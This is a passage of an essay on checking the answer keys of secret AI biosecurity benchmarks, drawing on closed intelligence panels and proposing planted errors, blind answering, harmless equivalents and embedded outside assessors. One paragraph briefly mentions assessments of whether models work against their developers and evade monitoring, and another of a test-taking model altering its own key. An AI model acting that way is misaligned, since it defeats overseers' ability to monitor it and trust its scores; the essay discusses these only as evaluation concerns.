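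The biological sciences advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) see classified evidence. The government does not publish their names, although they may identify themselves. Almost nothing official is known about what they have agreed on. *ODNI Advisors on Bio Sciences Keep Low Profile* (Aftergood, 2010) reported that ODNI, in response to a public-records request in 2010, said it could not disclose a single fact about the group's actions or accomplishments.

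More recent information comes mainly from a political dispute about the origin of COVID-19. At a Senate hearing in May 2026 (transcribed in Rev's *COVID-19 Whistleblower Hearing*), committee chairman Rand Paul described the group as part of a small circle of scientists and officials who reviewed one another's work and presented the result as independent. James Erdman, a CIA officer who had investigated the pandemic's origin for the Director of National Intelligence, testified that members had received research money from public health agencies while advising on biological threats. He alleged that this created conflicts of interest that nobody had monitored.

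These are allegations, and both sides of the dispute have political motives. U.S. Right to Know's *CIA whistleblower alleges COVID lab-leak findings were suppressed by agency* reports that the CIA called the hearing "dishonest political theater". It also reports that Erdman co-founded a group that has strongly criticised the government's pandemic policies, and that he acknowledged finding no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. A month later, the Director of National Intelligence released files to support similar charges. DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove*, called the release a case study in politicising intelligence.

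Erdman wrote that Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher whom he and Paul identified as a member of the group, gave intelligence officials a presentation in January 2020 that discussed a possible laboratory leak, and sent a version without that discussion two days later. If this is accurate, an outsider still cannot tell why the discussion was removed. Baric may have been protecting his field, officials may have steered him, or he may have changed his mind about a speculative slide. In 2021, he signed a public letter in *Science* that asked for a proper investigation of both a natural and a laboratory origin.

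Erdman also described two closed groups whose majorities disagreed. By his account, eight of ten CIA analysts who re-examined the origin of COVID-19 in 2022 and 2023 leaned towards a laboratory origin, while five of six officials at the National Intelligence Council had favoured a natural one. If his numbers are right, one majority was wrong, but no evidence comparable to the Sverdlovsk fieldwork has shown which. The Experts Group's record therefore can't be scored on COVID-19 or on the questions that remain entirely secret, so it is unclear whether a wider group would have improved its advice.

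The group's future is also unclear, because the intelligence centre that managed it was in its last weeks in April 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Comment le renseignement américain s'attaque au défi des biotechnologies* (2026).

The same people appear on several of these panels. Keim, who kept the duplicate anthrax sample, was acting chair of the NSABB when it judged the bird flu papers. David Relman, who had told Congress in 2005 how few biologists worked in intelligence, was a member of that board and vice-chair of the National Academies' anthrax review. *ODNI BSEG Group Composition and some emails*, a social media thread by Demaneuf, also lists Relman as a member of the Experts Group in 2020, based on released emails. Such overlap is to be expected when few people are qualified and trusted, but it means that the panels' verdicts are not fully independent of one another.

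### Science, sources and pressure

The only clear scientific error by trusted experts in these cases was the misreading of the silicon in the anthrax powder. Adding people with different skills also worked best in that case. The first bird flu verdict was based on incomplete information, and calling it an error would require knowing how dangerous full publication would have been.

Sources that gave false information did more damage. Curveball misled the intelligence agencies, and Soviet officials misled outside scientists about Sverdlovsk. A mistake in a published protocol can mislead validators in the same way.

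Political pressure is harder to identify, because it leaves the same public record as honest agreement. The 2005 commission found no evidence that politicians had made analysts change their prewar judgments about Iraqi weapons, but it described a climate that discouraged doubt. *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (Vogel, 2013) examines cases including the Iraqi trailers and Soviet anthrax weapons, and argues that social factors in laboratories, organisations and politics have all shaped American assessments of biological weapons. On this view, the three causes often overlap. Analysts who expect to find mobile laboratories will question an informant less and more readily mistake a hydrogen generator for a laboratory.

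### Why no error rate follows

The failures in these cases do not show that closed panels are usually wrong, because panels that fail badly are more likely to be investigated. Helping to justify a war on false grounds leads to several investigations. When a panel correctly identifies a harmless powder, nobody investigates, and its report may stay secret for decades.

Suppose closed panels have given 1,000 verdicts, and the public learns of only 1% of the correct ones. The table shows two invented possibilities.

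| | Few errors, often exposed | Many errors, seldom exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 50 | 200 |
| Chance that the public learns of a wrong verdict | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong verdicts the public knows about | 25 | 20 |
| Correct verdicts the public knows about | 9.5 | 8 |
| Share of known verdicts that are wrong | 72% | 71% |

The public record looks almost the same in both columns, although panels in the second are wrong four times as often. Someone would need to know how often errors become public to tell the columns apart, and secrecy hides that rate. In both columns, the known cases also make panels look far less accurate than they are.

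Counting panels' unchallenged verdicts as successes also creates a bias in the other direction, because it misses the errors among them. The anthrax powder, the trailers and the Sverdlovsk outbreak all left physical evidence that someone could examine later, but many panels judge questions that are never tested.

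## Checks that do not rely on validators agreeing

The owner of a secret test can check its validators' judgment without waiting for a war or an outbreak to show whether they were right. An experimenter can check some of the answers now, and the owner can measure how good the validators are by giving them items whose answers it already knows.

### Running the experiment

*ABC-Bench* includes a harmless example of a laboratory check. In one task, an AI model writes a script for a liquid-handling robot, a machine that moves small, measured amounts of liquid between containers. The script has to make the robot perform Gibson assembly, a standard way of joining pieces of DNA. A program normally marks the script with the help of a simulator, checking whether it runs and whether the volumes, ingredients and incubation are correct. People wrote these criteria, which serve as the answer key, so the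 key could contain a mistake that all of those people shared.

The experimenters also tried the task on a real robot. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions from a commercial DNA kit, webcam photographs of the robot's work surface and a list of what each well contained. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the script. When the robot's software rejected a script, a human helper passed the error message back to the model but did not fix the script. After the robot ran the script, the experimenters put the product into bacteria and sent the resulting clones to a sequencing company. All three runs produced the expected DNA.

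Three runs are not many, since a procedure with only a 37% chance of working would still succeed three times in a row about one time in 20. Other assemblies might also fail more often, because the DNA came with the kit and one piece was a control that the supplier includes to show that the kit works.

The scripts did better in the laboratory than in the simulator. The experimenters suspect this is because the model didn't always check its own work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory the helper kept returning error messages until the script ran. If so, a low simulated score may partly reflect unchecked mistakes, and it would understate what the model could achieve with a patient helper.

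The same method can test an answer key more directly. The criteria are too strict if a script that fails the marking program still joins the DNA, and too loose if a script with full marks doesn't. For the cell-culture item, a biologist could grow healthy cells until they are overcrowded and see whether the medium turns yellow.

An experiment can expose a mistake that every specialist shares, which no vote can. In the 1,000-item example, well-run experiments would expose all 30 wrong keys that rested on a shared belief. Each experiment would take time and materials, though. Whoever ran it could probably guess the question, so the owner would have to trust that person as well. Experiments also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the key, such as a bad batch of cells, so a surprising result needs repeating before anyone changes the key.

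An owner who can't afford to test every item can test a random sample. If a laboratory tests 30 randomly chosen items and finds all 30 keys right, the error rate among the items that a laboratory could test is probably below 10%. If the error rate were 10%, all 30 keys would be right only about 4% of the time.

But an owner can't use this method for many of the items that most need secrecy. Nobody should grow, alter or spread a dangerous pathogen to check the answer to a test question. The result could also be hazardous, as the dispute over the bird flu papers showed. The sample of 30 would therefore come from the least hazardous items, and its error rate might not hold for the rest. Items about rarely studied viruses probably rest on fewer published experiments, so their authors could more easily be wrong.

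### Planting wrong keys

A test's owner can also add questions with deliberately wrong answer keys to the set that validators review, and count how many the validators catch. Software engineers call the equivalent technique error seeding. Makers of AI tests already check models in a similar way, by inserting mistakes into published laboratory instructions and asking the model to find them.

Suppose the owner plants 20 wrong keys and the validators catch 14, or 70%. The standard error of that rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the range is roughly 50% to 90%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, is 48% to 85%. Halving the margin would take about 80 planted errors.

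Suppose the validators in the same review also catch 21 real errors. If they catch real errors as often as planted ones, the owner can estimate the total number of real errors by dividing 21 by the share of planted errors caught, then subtract 21 to estimate how many are left.

| Catch rate | Real wrong keys before review | Wrong keys left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 44 | 23 |
| 70% | 30 | 9 |
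| 85% | 25 | 4 |

This is a wide range, but it is more than an owner can learn from the validators' agreement.

The calculation probably makes the test look better than it is, because planted errors are likely to be easier to catch than real ones. The person planting an error usually changes a correct answer key, so the result resembles a slip. A real error has already got past the question's author, who believed it. Someone can deliberately plant an error that rests on a mistaken belief only if they know the belief is mistaken.

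If a test's owner plants errors to measure how many the validators catch, and those errors are easier to spot than the real ones, the owner could greatly underestimate how many real errors remain. Suppose a test has 40 wrong answer keys, of which 20 are slips and 20 come from beliefs that most specialists share. The validators catch 70% of the slips and 10% of the shared errors, so they find 14 + 2 = 16. If the owner planted only slips, the validators would catch 70% of those too. The owner would then estimate that the test had started with about 23 wrong keys and that seven remained, when 24 did.

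More realistic planted errors would help. A test's owner could collect errors that real reviewers approved and someone later exposed, such as the faulty virology questions in MMLU, and check that the validators hadn't already read about them. This collection would still leave out errors that nobody has noticed.

The owner should mix the items that have wrong answer keys with an equal number whose keys are known to be right. Otherwise, a validator who objects to everything would get a perfect score. A validator who catches 14 of 20 wrong keys knows the subject if they reject only one of the 20 right keys, but is mostly strict if they reject 12.

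Planted errors can also show whether validators miss the same ones. Two validators who each miss six of the 20 should have about 1.8 misses in common (6 × 6 / 20) if their misses are unrelated. An overlap of five or six would happen by chance only about once in 450 reviews. An owner who saw that much overlap would know not to count the two validators as independent opinions, whatever the cause.

Planting errors adds little risk of leaking the test, because the people who see the planted errors already have permission to see the test. It does take up validators' time, and someone must remove the errors before a model takes the test. Validators who know about the planted errors may also be more careful than usual, which would make the measured catch rate higher than the rate in ordinary reviews. The public descriptions of VCT, HPCT and BioTIER give no catch rate of this kind, so there is no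 real figure to replace the invented 70%.

### Answering before seeing the key

In blind answering, validators write down their own answers before they see the key or one another's views. This matters most when they are unsure. Suppose the key has the wrong answer for a true-or-false statement and none of three validators knows the right one. If the owner shows them the key's answer with a plausible reason, all three may well approve it. If they have to answer first, they will guess, and all three will match the wrong answer only one time in eight.

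Three guessing validators would also all match a *right* mark only one time in eight, so an owner who removes every item with a mismatch would lose many sound ones. It is better to let validators answer "don't know", or at least say how sure they are, so that the owner can tell a confident objection from a guess and look for someone who does know.

Blind answering prevents copying, including the less obvious kind in which a validator reads the author's explanation and can no longer think of a different one. This matters because the students in the Zurich experiment readily moved towards one another's guesses. But blind answering doesn't prevent errors caused by beliefs that validators already hold, such as the school rule that misled people about the rolling circle.

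The main drawback is the extra time. At the 15 to 30 minutes per question that virologists had for VCT, three validators would need between about 210 and 420 hours in total to answer all 279 questions in the July 2026 version. Reading a key and agreeing with it is much faster, which may be why an owner in a hurry would prefer it. But no additional person has to see the questions, so an owner who already has three validators can't reasonably refuse on grounds of secrecy.

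### Outsiders and harmless equivalents

An owner could also look for a validator from another country or a neighbouring field, or one who uses a different technique, since people with different methods tend to find different items hard. For example, microscopists at Sandia corrected a senior virologist's reading of the anthrax powder.

Validators with different backgrounds can still make the same mistakes, as programmers at two distant universities did in geometry. A validator from a neighbouring field may also object to an item because they don't know how the work is done. Each added validator is another person who could leak the item, and US clearance rules bar nearly all foreigners from classified items.

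A harmless equivalent avoids part of this problem. The owner keeps the original item secret and writes a second one that depends on the same fact but involves nothing dangerous. Specialists anywhere can then check the second item without a clearance or an NDA, and experimenters can test it in an ordinary laboratory. The harmless DNA in the ABC-Bench experiment served as such an equivalent for the robot task, since the model had to get the same kind of procedure right.

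An equivalent is useful only if it tests the same fact as the withheld item. Suppose a withheld item describes a failed attempt to grow a dangerous virus, and the marked answer is that the host cells were unhealthy beforehand because the medium had become too acidic. That fact is about the cells, so an equivalent that leaves out the virus still tests it. But if the marked answer depends on how long this particular virus survives outside a cell, an equivalent about a harmless relative tests a different fact, and the two viruses may not behave alike.

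Someone with access to both items has to decide whether they match, and that person belongs to the pool, so the original mistake can recur. If virologists wrongly believe that the dangerous virus behaves like its harmless relative, they will write the wrong key for the withheld item and also approve the equivalent as a fair substitute. Outside experts will then correctly confirm the key for the harmless virus, and everyone will be more confident in the wrong key for the withheld item. A validator who approves a match should therefore have to write down what would make the two answers differ, which at least gives a colleague something specific to dispute.

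Even an imperfect equivalent may be better than another validator with the same training. In the earlier example, 30 wrong keys rest on a shared belief. Suppose 60% of their equivalents test the same fact and outside experts catch 80% of the errors in those. The experts would expose about 14 of the 30 wrong keys, while another validator who held the belief would expose none. Both percentages are invented, and the first would probably be lower for items about the virus itself than for items about cells or equipment.

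A list of equivalents could reveal which problems the owner considers important. Mixing in unrelated questions would make this harder to see, but the outside experts would have to answer those too.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside assessors access to their internal systems. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had listed protection against blind spots as one reason to involve outsiders. An assessor inside a company could, in principle, read a secret test's validation records and find out whether the test's owner had overruled an objection.

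Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, but it decides what falls into them, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

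凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR for assessing it and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Critics still see a possible conflict of interest in the arrangement and want stronger government regulation.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR used its right to describe redactions to tell readers this and to list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A few weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had written *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or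 redact any part of it, but Anthropic redacted nothing. The report written under the better terms was therefore less complete, probably because research speed is a more commercially sensitive subject.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce has less access than an OpenAI employee. OpenAI approves the project's staff and can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI declined.

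Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the conditions. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm it. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

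None of the four OpenAI assignments includes checking the answer keys of biology tests. The assignments cover whether models work against their developers, whether monitoring would catch this, and how well the company's own alignment tests work. METR's two reports on Anthropic concern research speed and misalignment. Anthropic also names SecureBio, which employs people who know virology, as an evaluator. But SecureBio made VCT, HPCT and ABC-Bench, so it would be checking its own answers if its work for Anthropic extended to the keys of those tests.

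An assessor who knows no virology can't spot a wrong answer in the key, whatever the contract allows. They could still check whether validators answered blind, count the objections and find out what the owner did about each one. These checks would show if a company had ignored an objection from its fourth validator, but not if all four validators had made the same mistake.

Under their redaction terms, METR and Apollo can report that a company withheld evidence, and how much this weakens their conclusions, without revealing the evidence. A validator's NDA could include the same right. The validator could then tell the public, for instance, that they disputed 12 answer keys and the test's owner changed five, without disclosing anything about a virus.

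Outside assessment can be expensive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Far less money would pay for planted errors and many harmless laboratory tests, though it wouldn't quickly produce more specialists in rare viruses. The announcement also says that no standards yet exist for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report it.

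### Two years of open review

Publishing an answer for anyone to check doesn't guarantee that someone will find the error. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was designed to resist attack by quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of open expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's cryptographic keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported.

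HAWK's reviewers had the full design and strong professional reasons to break it, but they still missed an attack, so a biology item could also pass years of public scrutiny with a wrong answer key. Open review still seems better than secrecy, because Anthropic could attack HAWK without asking its designers for permission, and the designers could check the mathematics themselves instead of taking a vote. HAWK is also a single case, known because the review failed, so we can't use it to estimate how often open review misses errors. Finding a new attack on a cryptographic scheme is also presumably much harder than noticing that a yellow medium doesn't prove contamination.

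The case also suggests using an AI model as an extra validator. If the owner runs the model on its own computers, no additional person has to see the items. SecureBio has already noticed a few VCT questions on which models' answers consistently differ from the experts' key, and those would be good candidates for a harmless equivalent or a laboratory test. However, a model trained on virologists' papers may well repeat their mistakes, so its agreement with the key is weaker evidence than its disagreement. If the model that will take the test can change the key, its score will mean very little, so the owner should use a model's disagreements only to choose which items people recheck.

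### What a test's maker could publish

Test makers can report the results of most of these checks without revealing any items. The table gives invented figures for a 300-item test.

| What to publish | Invented example | What it would tell a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Number of validators | 14 in total, usually three per item and never fewer than two | How few people stand behind each key |
| Ties to authors | 190 items had at least one validator who had never worked or published with the author and didn't work for the test's maker | How many keys had a check from someone unconnected |
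| Agreement before discussion | All first answers matched the key on 71% of drafts, including drafts later removed | How much discussion and deletion contributed to the final consensus |
| Planted errors | Validators caught 14 of 20 wrong keys and rejected one of 20 right ones | How well the validators detect at least the easier errors |
| Corrections | Nine wrong keys corrected since release, 11 ambiguous items removed, 20 items retired because they had leaked | Whether anyone still looks for errors, and what they find |

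The agreement figure has to include drafts that the owner later removed, because deleting every disputed item guarantees full agreement on the rest. The corrections also need stated reasons, or they would be as hard to interpret as VCT's drop from 322 questions to 279.

In a very small field, some of these figures could identify people. If only two laboratories work on a virus, a note that one validator of an item once worked with its author may reveal who the validator is. Reporting totals for the whole test avoids this. The test's owner could also give the item-by-item records to an outside assessor, who could confirm the totals without knowing any virology.

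Makers may be reluctant to be the first to publish a catch rate. A rate of 70% looks worse than a rival's report that experts validated every item, even if the rival's validators would have caught only eight of the 20.
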